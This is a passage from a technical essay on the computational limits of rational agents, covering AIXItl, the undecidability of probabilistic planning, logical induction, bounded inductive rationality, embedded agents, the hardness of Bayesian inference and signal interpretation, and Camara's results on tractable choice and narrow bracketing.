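AIXItl takes on the order of t · 2ˡ computation steps to choose each action, after an initial search through proofs that takes time exponential in their maximum length. If programs are limited to 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of code, a machine that does a billion steps a second needs about 40 trillion years to choose one action, even if each program runs for only one step. AIXItl also uses about 2ˡ times as much computation as any of the programs it is compared with, so it doesn't show how a machine with only t steps available should use them.

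### Planning without a deadline

Some planning questions are undecidable even when the agent knows the probability of every transition. Suppose an agent wants to reach a goal state and may take as many steps as it likes. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no program can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. The corresponding questions about POMDPs with an unlimited horizon are also undecidable, whether the agent is maximising total, discounted (later rewards count for less) or average reward. With a fixed number of steps there are only finitely many plans, so a program can try them all.

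The result holds even when the agent observes nothing along the way, in which case a plan is a list of actions. Madani and colleagues start from a theorem about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read a list of symbols and change state at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. If each symbol is treated as an action and the machine's accepting state as the goal, finding a good plan means finding a list that the machine is likely to accept. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda first proved in 1969 that the problem of finding such a list is undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) sets out a later proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, which goes back to ideas of Rūsiņš Freivalds.

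The proof turns the halting problem into a planning problem. It uses a simple computer with a finite control and two counters, each holding a whole number of any size. Such a computer can do anything a Turing machine can, so no program can determine in general whether it stops. Condon and Lipton construct an automaton that checks a written record of the computer's run from start to finish. The record shows each counter's value as a row of identical symbols. An automaton with finite memory can check almost everything in the record, but it can't count high enough to check that a counter's value at one step matches its value at the next.

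It makes up for this by tossing coins. To check whether a row of i symbols is as long as a row of j symbols, it tosses a red coin twice for each symbol in the first row and an orange coin twice for each symbol in the second. It also tosses a blue coin and a green coin once each for every symbol in the two rows. Call a coin lucky if it comes up heads every time. If only red or orange coins are lucky, the outcome is "different", and if only blue or green coins are lucky, it is "same". The outcome is nearly always neither.

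If the rows are equally long, all four coins get the same number of tosses, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. If the rows have lengths 10 and 22, the red coin gets 20 tosses, so it is lucky with probability 2⁻²⁰. Blue and green get 32 tosses each, so the chance that either is lucky is at most 2⁻³¹. "Different" is therefore at least about 2,000 times as likely as "same". The automaton also tracks the difference between the rows modulo 12, which detects every mismatch smaller than 12.

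The automaton runs this test on every pair of neighbouring counter values in the record. The record passes if every test comes out "same" and fails if every test comes out "different". Both outcomes are extremely unlikely, so the plan repeats the same record a huge number of times. The automaton accepts as soon as one copy passes and rejects once ten copies have failed. A correct record is as likely to pass as to fail each time, so the probability of ten fails before the first pass is 1 in 1,024. A false record is about 2,000 times as likely to fail as to pass, so ten fails almost certainly come first.

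If the computer stops, some plan succeeds with a probability above 99 per cent, and if it never stops, every plan succeeds with a probability of at most 1 per cent. A program that could tell these two cases apart would solve the halting problem, so no program can reliably approximate the best chance of success either. Discounting makes approximation possible. If rewards are at most 1 and each step counts for 90 per cent of the one before, everything after the first 100 steps is worth less than 0.0003 in total, so a program can ignore it and solve the remaining finite problem. With discounting, only the exact question of whether a policy beats the threshold is undecidable.

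The problem can be undecidable even in a small environment. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs a single seven-state automaton for which the problem is undecidable when only the probabilities of the starting states vary. The plans can also be extremely long. Rote estimates that in Condon and Lipton's proof, a computer that stops after m steps requires about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions of the record, which is 8 × 10⁶⁰ for m = 10.

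### Certainty about every theorem

The laws of probability require logical omniscience, which is a third source of incomputability. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must give probability 1 to every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet.

No program can assign probability 1 to every provable statement of arithmetic and probability 0 to every disprovable one. Take any program that assigns a probability to every arithmetical statement, and write a second program, d, that looks up the probability of the statement "d outputs yes". If this probability is above ½, d outputs "no", and otherwise it outputs "yes". Since d stops, listing its steps proves which answer it gives. If d outputs "no", the statement is provably false and should have had probability 0. If d outputs "yes", the statement is provably true and should have had probability 1.

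The usual argument for the laws of probability is about betting. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.9 to a statement that is provable. It will then buy or sell, at what it considers the fair price of €0.90, a ticket that pays €1 if the statement is true. A bookmaker who has the proof buys a ticket from the agent for €0.90 and collects €1. The agent was bound to lose 10 cents, which is supposed to show that its probabilities were irrational.

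Ian Hacking challenged this in 1967 in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, which took up Savage's problem about the digits of π. The bookmaker in the story wins because he knows something the agent doesn't. Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. A statement is personally possible for someone if they do not know it to be false. They may know some premises without knowing everything that follows from them. An agent is then incoherent only if it accepts bets that must lose given what it knows.

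Hacking's rule deals with the betting argument, I. J. Good's worry about changing one's mind after more thought, and people who don't know all of mathematics. But it is a weak requirement. Someone who has never thought about a question can satisfy it with almost any odds, and the rule doesn't indicate which odds would be sensible.

In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) looks for a standard for judging the probabilities we give to mathematical statements we haven't settled. For example, if all you know about a remote decimal digit of π is that it is odd, a probability of one in five for each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 seems right. MacFie considers methods that handle a whole class of statements within a limit on computation, and scores them by their average accuracy on the statements that tend to come up. He doesn't score single statements because the best probability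 for one is always 1 or 0, and some trivial program outputs it. He uses average accuracy because, if methods were judged by their worst case, giving ½ to everything would be best unless the method could solve every problem exactly.

### A market in mathematical statements

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a different standard, the logical induction criterion. It keeps the idea that a rational agent should not lose money to a bookmaker, but limits how much computing the bookmaker can do.

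The agent's probabilities are prices in a market. On each day n, the agent sets prices for finitely many statements, and a ticket for a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. A separate program searches for proofs and publishes the theorems it finds. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, in time polynomial in n, and whose trades vary continuously with the prices. Each day, the trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed debt but have no upper limit. The agent meets the criterion if no trader exploits the market.

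Suppose a quick method can list a series of theorems whose proofs are very long, and the market keeps pricing new ones at €0.90. A trader could buy one ticket, wait for the proof, collect €1, and then buy the next. It would never risk more than the price of one ticket, but its profits would grow without limit. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore approach 1 along any such list, and do so long before the proofs appear. Similarly, if no quick method predicts certain remote decimal digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" must approach 1/10 along the series. The price of each statement also approaches a limit over time. These limits satisfy the laws of probability, with 1 for provable statements, 0 for refutable ones, and something in between for the rest.

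Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a program that meets the criterion. On day n it takes the first n traders from a list of all traders, limits each one's budget and adds up their trades. It then searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trades would gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because the trades vary continuously with the prices.

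This program is far too slow to use, and the criterion does not guarantee how soon the prices become accurate. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory lacks any effective estimate of the computation required. Part of this gap is permanent. The prices do converge, but no program can work out in general when they will be close to their final values. Suppose one could calculate, for every statement, a day by which its price is within ¼ of its final value. Then a program d could look up the price of "d outputs yes" on that day and output "no" if it is above ½ and "yes" otherwise. The final price would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the price on that day would be at least ½ away from it, which contradicts the assumption.

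### Learning which advice to trust

Logical induction is about beliefs, and *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward (between 0 and 1), and then receives the actual reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which might be all the programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and estimates its reward, and this estimate is called the hypothesis's promise.

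The agent is rational in this sense if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must test it by sometimes following its recommendation and keeping a running total of the rewards minus the promises. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this total falls without limit. It relies on this track record instead of requiring, as AIXItl does, a proof that a program never overestimates.

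For example, suppose that on day t the agent chooses between a known payment xₜ and a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π (0 or 1). Oesterheld and colleagues show how the conditions lead to the right behaviour.

- Under the first condition alone, the agent could take the bet every day and alternate its estimates between 0 and 1.
- One hypothesis is "take xₜ", with a promise of xₜ. Its record is always exactly 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some day on its estimates must be at least xₜ.
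- Another hypothesis is "take the bet", with a promise just below ½. If the agent can't predict the digits, this does slightly better than its promise on average. Its record therefore rises, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least that high too.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of xₜ and ½, and its rewards must match those estimates on average. If the agent cannot predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the bet when xₜ is below ½ and the payment when xₜ is above ½, with exceptions whose frequency tends to zero.

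Unlike the rule that troubled Savage, this criterion does not require the agent to calculate the digit, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that computationally bounded agents can meet it. But it concerns only the long run, so an agent that meets it may bet foolishly on the first thousand digits. Such an agent also aims for the best reward in each decision separately and ignores the effect on later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could determine the best use of, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

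### Agents inside their environment

In Hutter's formula, AIXI is separate from the world and interacts with it by sending actions and receiving percepts. Real agents are part of the world, and their hardware obeys the same laws as everything else. Abram Demski and Garrabrant call such agents embedded.

An embedded agent can't keep a complete record of the state of its environment, because its memory is only part of that environment. If a world consists of 20 on-off switches, 8 of which are the agent's memory, the world has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible states and the memory has 256, so each memory state has to represent 4,096 world states on average. The agent might still have a complete description of the world's laws if they are simple, and it can contain a copy of its own code, as d does.

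AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can compute or at least approximate from below. AIXI itself is incomputable, so it generally has no exact hypothesis for a world that contains a copy of itself.

Some difficulties would remain even with more memory, because the environment may react to what the agent is going to do. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two options. The first gives a reward of ½. The second gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this situation, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent knows every logical truth, including what its own program will choose. If it is going to choose the first option, the second is worth 1, so it should choose the second. If it is going to choose the second, the second is worth 0, so it should choose the first. So no agent can both know the values of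 the two options and choose the better one.

An agent that meets the criterion avoids this problem. The hypothesis "take the first option", with a promise of ½, always has a record of 0, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least ½. The second option gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so in the long run the agent must take the first nearly every time. The example is artificial, but players in a game also try to predict each other, and there the theory gives less guidance. Two such agents playing each other can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself, including cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

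### Finite agents in finite worlds

A decision rule can be uncomputable only if it covers infinitely many situations. A real agent has a finite memory and a finite life, so it will face only finitely many, and a program can contain a table that lists the right action for each. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's optimal policy for any one fixed lifetime is finite and therefore computable, which is why they treat the lifetime as an input. A program can also solve the halting problem for a machine with b bits of memory, because after 2ᵇ steps the machine has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever.

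The objection is correct that if the number of situations is finite, the right actions are computable in the strict sense, and the theorems above don't apply. But this shows only that a suitable program exists. For example, either "print yes" or "print no" correctly answers whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but nobody has proved which. The procedure for a finite machine is also impractical, since a machine with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

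The objection requires a deadline as well as a world with finitely many states. Rote's automaton has only seven states, but its problem is undecidable because there is no limit on the length of the plan. With a deadline, the agent can ignore plans that repeat a record 8 × 10⁶⁰ times, and it seems that no real agent loses anything by doing so.

The arguments about prediction also hold when computing time is finite. Suppose a program P has T steps to predict whether any given program will output "yes". A program d can run P on d's own code and output the opposite of P's prediction, which takes only slightly more than T steps. P is then wrong about d, even though both programs stop. So however much computing power an agent has, there are programs needing only slightly more that it can't predict in time, and another agent may be running one of them.

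## When working out what to believe takes too long

An agent with finitely many hypotheses can always apply Bayes' rule in principle, but it may miss its deadline, even with only two hypotheses and two options. The trader with the fruit crate had an easy task because the example supplied the likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. Agents often know how their evidence is produced but not the likelihoods, which can then be hard to work out.

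Suppose a weather station encrypts its forecast, rain or dry, with a public-key cipher before broadcasting it. Anyone can look up the encryption program and its key, but only the holder of a second, secret key can easily decrypt the messages. A listener without the secret key knows exactly how the station produces each broadcast. By Bayes' rule, a broadcast should make the listener certain of the forecast, because only one of the two forecasts could have produced it. But the listener would have to break the cipher to find out which one.

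The difficulty lies in reasoning backwards from a signal to the state of the world. Suppose a program turns the state and the results of r coin tosses into a signal. Producing a signal takes one run of the program. To find how likely a signal is in a given state, an agent must work out what fraction of the 2ʳ possible sequences of tosses would produce it. With 100 tosses, there are far too many to check one by one. Some programs allow a shortcut, but the question is whether all of them do.

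### Inference in Bayesian networks

Researchers first studied this question for Bayesian networks, or belief networks, which compactly describe many uncertain facts. Each fact is a node in a diagram, with arrows coming from the facts that directly influence it. Each node has a small table that gives the fact's probability for each combination of those influences. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of a complete situation.

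For the 30 yes-or-no facts about the fruit crate, a network needs at most 240 numbers if no fact has more than three direct influences. Reasoning from such a short description can still be slow. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that finding the most probable situation given the evidence is NP-hard even when the description's length grows only in proportion to the number of facts.

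Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is also NP-hard to compute the exact probability of one fact given some others. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that a network can encode satisfiability (SAT), the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Each variable becomes a coin toss, and a final node is true exactly when the formula is. The final node has a probability above zero only if some assignment makes the formula true.

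Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating the probability is also NP-hard. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can always come within a fixed factor of the right answer, or within a fixed margin of it. According to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* (2023), this second limit holds for every margin below ½. Always guessing ½ is never off by more than ½, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller error in general than that guess does.

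An alarm connected to 31 coins shows why even a very rough estimate can be hard. Twenty coins stand for the variables of a formula, ten are spare, and one is a switch. If the switch lands heads, the alarm sounds when the 20 coins make the formula true. If it lands tails, the alarm sounds only when all 30 other coins land heads. We hear the alarm and want the probability that the switch landed heads. If no assignment makes the formula true, this probability is 0. If at least one does, the alarm sounds for at least 1,024 sequences with the switch on heads and only one with it on tails, so the probability is above 0.999. An estimate that is off by 0.49 would therefore still be enough to tell whether the formula can be true. The same construction works for any number of variables.

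Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that the hardness result applies to networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. The alarm's table, for example, contains only 0s and 1s. Huggins describes their randomised method, which gives good estimates in polynomial time if changing a fact's influences never changes its probabilities by too large a factor. Estimating probabilities is therefore easier in networks where every fact stays somewhat random whatever the state of its influences.

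### A fixed choice with a varying signal

An agent deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know whether rain is likely enough to justify carrying one, not the exact probability of rain. Choosing well might therefore be easier than computing probabilities. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Yi Liu, 2026) examines whether this is true. The paper is a preprint dated 31 August 2026, so other researchers have had only weeks to check it, although its proofs use standard reductions from well-known problems.

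Liu fixes the possible states of the world, their prior probabilities, the actions and the utilities, and varies only the process that generates the signal. Liu represents this process as a circuit of simple logic gates that takes the state and some random bits as input and outputs the signal as a string of bits. Circuits are a general choice because any program that runs for a limited number of steps can be rewritten as a circuit without becoming much larger.

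The agent receives the circuit's description and the signal, then chooses an action using a decision rule that Liu calls a selector. A selector is tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the combined length of the description and the signal. Hardness results about choice, such as Modibo Camara's from 2022, often depend on the number of options growing, but here there can be just two.

The umbrella choice has these utilities:

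| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Leave it | 0.2 | 1 |

If p is the probability of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 0.6 + 0.2p and leaving it is worth 1 − 0.8p, so the agent should take it when p is above 0.4. Before any signal arrives, rain and dry weather are equally likely.

### Always making the best choice

If one action is best in every state, the agent can ignore the signal and always take that action. Liu's Theorem 1 shows that, if P and PP differ, this is the only case in which a tractable selector makes the Bayes-optimal choice for every circuit and every signal. In the umbrella example, no action is best in every state, because leaving the umbrella behind is better only in dry weather.

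The proof uses majority satisfiability, the PP-complete problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. For the umbrella choice, the reduction can turn any formula into a circuit that either beeps or stays silent. The circuit picks an assignment at random and checks whether it makes the formula true. If it does, the circuit beeps with probability 5/8 in any weather. If it doesn't, the circuit beeps with probability 3/8 in rain and 7/8 in dry weather.

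Let z be the fraction of assignments that make the formula true. The likelihood of a beep is then (3 + 2z)/8 in rain and (7 − 2z)/8 in dry weather. With even odds beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(rain | beep) = (3 + 2z) / ((3 + 2z) + (7 − 2z)) = 0.3 + 0.2z

This is above 0.4 exactly when z is above ½. An agent that always chooses correctly after a beep would therefore solve majority satisfiability. Building the circuit requires only the formula, not the value of z. If z were exactly ½, both actions would be equally good, so Liu adjusts the circuit to rule out ties.

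The circuit has only two signals, so the problem is hard even with few signals to interpret. But in the hard cases, the choice matters little. The two actions differ in expected utility by 0.2 times the distance between z and ½. With 100 variables, z can exceed ½ by a single assignment out of 2¹⁰⁰, and choosing wrongly then loses less than 10⁻³⁰ in expected utility. When z is well away from ½, the agent can find out which side it is on by trying a few thousand random assignments. So Theorem 1 rules out exact optimality but leaves open whether an agent could come close enough for any practical purpose.

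### Doing well after every signal

A natural relaxation is to require only that the agent's expected utility be at least some fraction c of the best available, whatever signal it receives. An agent that ignores the signal can already guarantee something. Always taking the umbrella gives the best possible utility in rain and 60 per cent of it in dry weather. Never taking it gives only 25 per cent in rain. The best guarantee without using the signal is therefore 60 per cent. Liu's general formula for this benchmark is

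γ = max over actions a of [ min over states θ of u(a, θ) / M(θ) ]

where M(θ) is the highest utility available in state θ.

Theorem 2 shows that, if P and NP differ, no tractable deterministic selector can guarantee a fraction above γ for every circuit. For the umbrella choice, no such selector can guarantee even 61 per cent.

To see why, suppose a tractable selector guaranteed 61 per cent, and take a formula with 100 variables. Setting the first variable to true gives a shorter formula, A, and setting it to false gives another, B. Build a circuit that sets the remaining 99 variables by coin toss. In rain it beeps if the tosses make A true, and in dry weather it beeps if they make B true. Then use the selector to choose what to do after a beep.

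If the selector takes the umbrella, we can discard B. If B could be true and A could not, a beep would prove that the weather is dry, and taking the umbrella would give only 60 per cent of the best utility. So if either formula can be true, A can. If the selector leaves the umbrella, we can discard A by the same argument, since leaving it when rain is certain would give only 25 per cent. Repeating this for each remaining variable leaves one complete assignment after 100 questions. The original formula can be true only if this assignment makes it true, which is quick to check. The selector would therefore give a fast method for SAT.

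Randomising helps a little. An agent that ignores the signal and takes the umbrella with a probability of about 65 per cent is guaranteed, on average, about 74 per cent of the best utility in either weather. Liu shows that guaranteeing more than this is again intractable, under a similar assumption about randomised methods.

A wrong choice can be harmful in these examples, but the signal that causes the difficulty is extremely rare. If many assignments made A or B true, the agent could find one by guessing. In the hard cases, perhaps one sequence of tosses in 2⁹⁹ produces a beep. An agent that will receive a million signals in its life can safely ignore such a beep, so a guarantee that covers every signal is stricter than most agents need.

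### Doing well on average

Liu therefore also considers the average over all the signals a circuit produces, weighted by how often each occurs. Always taking the umbrella earns 0.7 on average, and an agent that always knew the weather would earn 0.9. Ignoring the signal therefore guarantees at least 0.7/0.9, or about 78 per cent, of what the best rule earns. Theorem 3 shows that, if the complexity classes BPP and SZK differ, no tractable deterministic selector can guarantee a higher percentage for every circuit.

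BPP contains the problems that a randomised polynomial-time method answers correctly at least two times in three. SZK contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether two circuits that output random strings have nearly the same distribution or distributions that hardly overlap.

This comparison becomes an umbrella choice if one circuit generates the signal in rain and the other generates it in dry weather. Suppose a selector guarantees 80 per cent of the best possible average earnings. If the circuits' distributions hardly overlap, the signal almost reveals the weather, so the best rule earns nearly 0.9 and the selector earns at least about 0.72. If the distributions are nearly the same, the signal is almost worthless and no rule can earn much more than 0.70. Simulating the selector's earnings therefore shows which case holds. By Liu's formula, about 200,000 simulated days of each kind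 of weather are enough to distinguish the two cases, however large the circuits are.

In the encrypted forecast, for example, the broadcasts for rain and for dry weather are never the same, so the best rule earns 0.9. If the cipher is secure, no tractable selector can tell them apart noticeably better than guessing, so a tractable selector earns about 0.70. Here the loss is large and occurs every day, because no single broadcast is common enough to learn from.

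Theorem 4 extends the result to selectors that use random numbers and are allowed to miss the target with some fixed probability. The 78 per cent limit stays the same.

With such selectors, the problem becomes tractable if the number of possible signals is small, meaning it grows at most polynomially with the length of the circuit's description. The agent simulates many rainy days and many dry days, counts how often each signal appears, and uses these frequencies as the likelihoods when it chooses. Suppose the agent wants a 99 per cent chance of achieving at least 95 per cent of the best average. With ten possible signals, Liu's bound requires about 10,000 simulated days of each kind. With 100-bit signals, it requires about 7 × 10³². Liu proves that methods based only on samples drawn in advance cannot improve much on this rate in the worst case. It is not known whether a deterministic selector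 could give an average guarantee when signals are few, but Liu expects that one could.

A problem with many possible signals can still be easy. A circuit might report the weather correctly and then add 100 random bits. It has more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible signals, but the agent only has to ignore the extra bits. Liu accepts that many circuits have a structure that makes good choices easy, and leaves identifying such structures to later work.

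### Do these results matter in practice?

Many cognitive scientists model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference, and they often reply to hardness results by arguing that the mind only approximates the calculation. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, answer that the approximations are generally intractable as well. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, the combination of true and false hypotheses that best fits the evidence. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable. Even finding one that reaches a given probability is NP-hard, whether that probability is 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

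Modellers can object that their approximate programs run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues don't dispute this, but argue that a program that performs well does so on the subset of inputs for which the problem is tractable. Their explanation doesn't rule out the weaker claim, familiar from the "as if" debate, that the problems people normally meet are easy.

Kwisthout and van Rooij (2013), in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, add that "approximation" can mean finding an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, one that resembles the best one, or one that is likely to be the best one. Success in one sense doesn't ensure success in another.

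They also examine a popular sampling method, in which the agent fills in the facts it can't observe at random, finds the best explanation for each version, and takes a majority vote. If there are two candidate explanations and one wins in 90 per cent of the versions, 11 samples give the right majority more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If it wins in only 50.1 per cent, the agent needs over a million samples to be right 99 per cent of the time. In a large network the margin can be much smaller than that. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) likewise prove, in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, that relaxing the problem in several ways that practitioners hope will save time does not make it efficient to solve.

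The objection that real problems have special structure is stronger, and Kwisthout and colleagues base their own proposal on it. A network's treewidth roughly measures how far its connections are from being local. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference is tractable when the treewidth is small and each variable has few possible values. Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, had already proposed judging theories of the mind by conditions like these instead of by polynomial time.

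Kwisthout and van Rooij ask anyone who relies on special structure for a precise definition of the approximation, a list of the features assumed to stay small, a proof that the problem is tractable when they do, and evidence that they are small where people reason well. For the majority vote, they provide the first three but only indirect evidence for the fourth. They argue that people probably learn networks with a small treewidth because simpler networks generalise better, and they know of no study confirming that a few samples are enough in human belief networks.

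Liu's results also concern the worst case, as Liu acknowledges. They rule out a selector that works quickly for every circuit, but a particular circuit may be easy. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) proposes treating such results as limits on the size of problem that a finite system can comfortably solve. This seems right for an actual agent, although a hardness proof does not establish what that size is.

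The worst-case objection is weakest when someone designs the signals to be hard to read. Ciphers are useful because nearly every message is hard to decrypt, so the encrypted forecast is hard to read on ordinary days too, not only in the worst case. Liu suggests studying senders who deliberately make their information hard to interpret. A company that prepares its own accounts might be such a sender. The objection is stronger for an agent that learns from weather or footprints, because natural signals aren't designed to be hard to read.

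All these theorems also rest on unproved conjectures, and the weaker guarantees depend on stronger conjectures. Theorem 1 assumes only that P and PP differ, which must be true if P and NP differ. Theorems 3 and 4 assume that BPP and SZK differ, a stronger assumption than P and NP differing. Most specialists believe this stronger assumption, and a fast method for every problem in SZK would break several ciphers. The results should therefore be stated conditionally, but the lack of proof is only a weak reason to expect the difficulty to disappear.

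A more serious limit on Liu's results is that an optimal rule can be easy to follow but hard to find. For any one circuit with two signals, there are only four ways to assign an umbrella decision to each signal, and a two-line program can follow the optimal one. That rule belongs to Feasible(M) for almost any machine, so the hard part is finding it. The same is true of the encrypted forecast, despite its enormous number of possible broadcasts. A short program containing the secret key would choose correctly every time, and the listener's machine could run it, but the listener has no quick way to find the key. Liu's theorems therefore limit agents that have to interpret unfamiliar processes as they meet them. An agent that deals with the same process all its life may already have the right responses built in, through evolution, training or a helpful designer.

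## When finding the best option takes too long

An agent that has the right probabilities for everything relevant to its choice can still fail to find the best option in time, because the number of options multiplies with each added decision. A shopper who decides whether to buy each of 40 products is choosing among 2⁴⁰ baskets, or about a trillion. If the value of each product doesn't depend on the others, the shopper can decide on them one at a time, with 40 comparisons. Camara (2021) concludes in *Computationally Tractable Choice* that few preferences allow a shortcut like this.

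### The tractability axiom

In Camara's model, an agent makes n decisions. Decision i has a result xᵢ between 0 and 1, such as the income from one asset or the amount consumed of one good, and each option in that decision is a lottery over xᵢ. The lotteries can be correlated, like the profits of two ice-cream companies. A menu lists the options for each decision, and the agent can choose any combination of one option per decision. With k options per decision, the menu grows in proportion to n, but the number of combinations is kⁿ.

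Camara calls a choice rule rational if it maximises the expected value of the same continuous utility function on every menu. That function need not represent what the agent cares about. The rule is tractable if a Turing machine can carry it out in time polynomial in the length of the menu. Camara assumes that menus list outcomes and probabilities plainly. Otherwise a company could make any investment decision hard by stating that its profits will be high if some difficult routing problem has a solution.

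The axiom restricts how a rule behaves across all menus but implies nothing about any single menu, because a program could store that menu's best answer.

### Theorem 1 and the risk-neutral investor

Preferences are symmetric if swapping the results of two decisions makes no difference, as for an investor who doesn't mind which asset the money comes from. A utility function is additively separable if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision:

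u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Camara's Theorem 1 shows that, if P and NP differ, a rational and tractable rule with symmetric preferences must have an additively separable utility function. An agent following such a rule chooses as if it considered each decision in isolation, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. Conversely, if the utility function is additively separable and the utilities are quick to compute, the best combination is easy to find.

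Suppose an investor cares only about total income, so that u(x) = f(x₁ + … + xₙ). This utility function is additively separable only if f is a straight line, which makes the investor risk-neutral. If f is the square root, the first unit of income adds 1 to utility and the second adds only 0.41, so the value of one asset's income depends on what the others pay. No tractable rule maximises the expected value of this function on every menu. The investor could follow a tractable rule by being cautious about each asset separately, but would then no longer care only about total income.

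### A worked case

Camara proves the theorem by showing that an agent who always found the best combination could also solve a hard problem in logic. The simplest case is a household that can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil, so its utility is the largest of the xᵢ. Suppose it orders three fruits and picks one of two delivery schedules for each. It will be home on only one of five weekdays, each equally likely. Its utility is 1 if any fruit arrives that day and 0 otherwise.

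| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | Monday, Thursday | Tuesday |
| Bananas | Monday, Friday | Wednesday |
| Cherries | Tuesday | Wednesday, Thursday, Friday |

A household that brackets narrowly picks, for each fruit, the schedule that delivers it on more days. It gets apples and bananas on schedule 1 and cherries on schedule 2. These deliveries cover every day except Tuesday and give an expected utility of 0.8. Moving the apples to schedule 2 raises expected utility to 1, even though apples then arrive on only one day.

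Three fruits give eight combinations to check, but 100 give about 10³⁰, and no known shortcut works for every table. Each weekday corresponds to an "or" statement. Monday's is "apples are on schedule 1 or bananas are on schedule 1", and Tuesday's is "apples are on schedule 2 or cherries are on schedule 1". The best combination makes as many of these statements true as possible. Computer scientists call this problem MAX 2-SAT, and it is NP-hard. Any list of such statements can be turned into a delivery table, so a quick method for the household would also solve MAX 2-SAT quickly.

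Other utility functions need a different construction. For an investor who likes risk and whose utility is the square of total income, two deliveries on the same day would be worth 4 and one would be worth 1, so the best combination would no longer be the one that covers the most days. Camara therefore splits each day into three equally likely parts, one for each way its statement can be true: both halves, only the first, or only the second. An option pays √(2/3) in the "both" part and 1 in the other two, provided it agrees with that part's description. The day's expected utility is then 14/9 if either or both halves of the statement are true, and 6/9 if neither is. The investor again does best by making the most statements true.

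These constructions depend on correlated lotteries. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) cites a result by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker that bracketing does no harm under constant absolute risk aversion, where an investor's attitude to risk does not change with wealth and utility is −e^(−c·total) for some constant c. If the assets pay out independently, expected utility is a product with one factor for each asset, and the investor can optimise each factor separately. So an investor who meets only independent assets may have an easy problem even though the utility function is not additively separable. Camara's theorem covers this investor only because the rule must also work on menus of correlated assets.

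### Preferences with a few links

Shoppers' preferences aren't symmetric, since a winter coat can't substitute for sunscreen. Theorems 2 and 3 drop the symmetry assumption and allow some decisions to affect each other.

The condition uses a diagram with a point for each decision and a link between two points if the gain from changing one result can depend on the other. Deleting points or merging linked pairs into single points can reduce the diagram until every remaining point is linked to every other. The largest number of points that can remain is the diagram's Hadwiger number, which measures how densely the decisions are connected. Camara calls a utility function Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

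Theorem 2 shows that expected utility maximisation is tractable only if the utility function is Hadwiger separable. The theorem assumes the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Roughly, the hypothesis is that solving a standard version of SAT takes exponential time even for a program given a limited amount of advice for each input length. With symmetric preferences, either every pair of decisions is linked or none is, so the condition reduces to additive separability.

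Conversely, if the utility function is Hadwiger separable, a program with advice can find the best combination quickly (Theorem 3). Camara's method, dynamic choice bracketing, finds the best choice for some decisions given each possible choice for others. Suppose someone is choosing between Chicago and Los Angeles and also deciding whether to buy each of 50 products, such as snow boots and petrol. The city affects the value of every product, but the products don't affect each other's value, so the Hadwiger number is 2 however many products there are. The person can plan the best purchases for each city and then compare the two plans. This takes about 200 evaluations, while checking every combination would take more than 2 × 10¹⁵.

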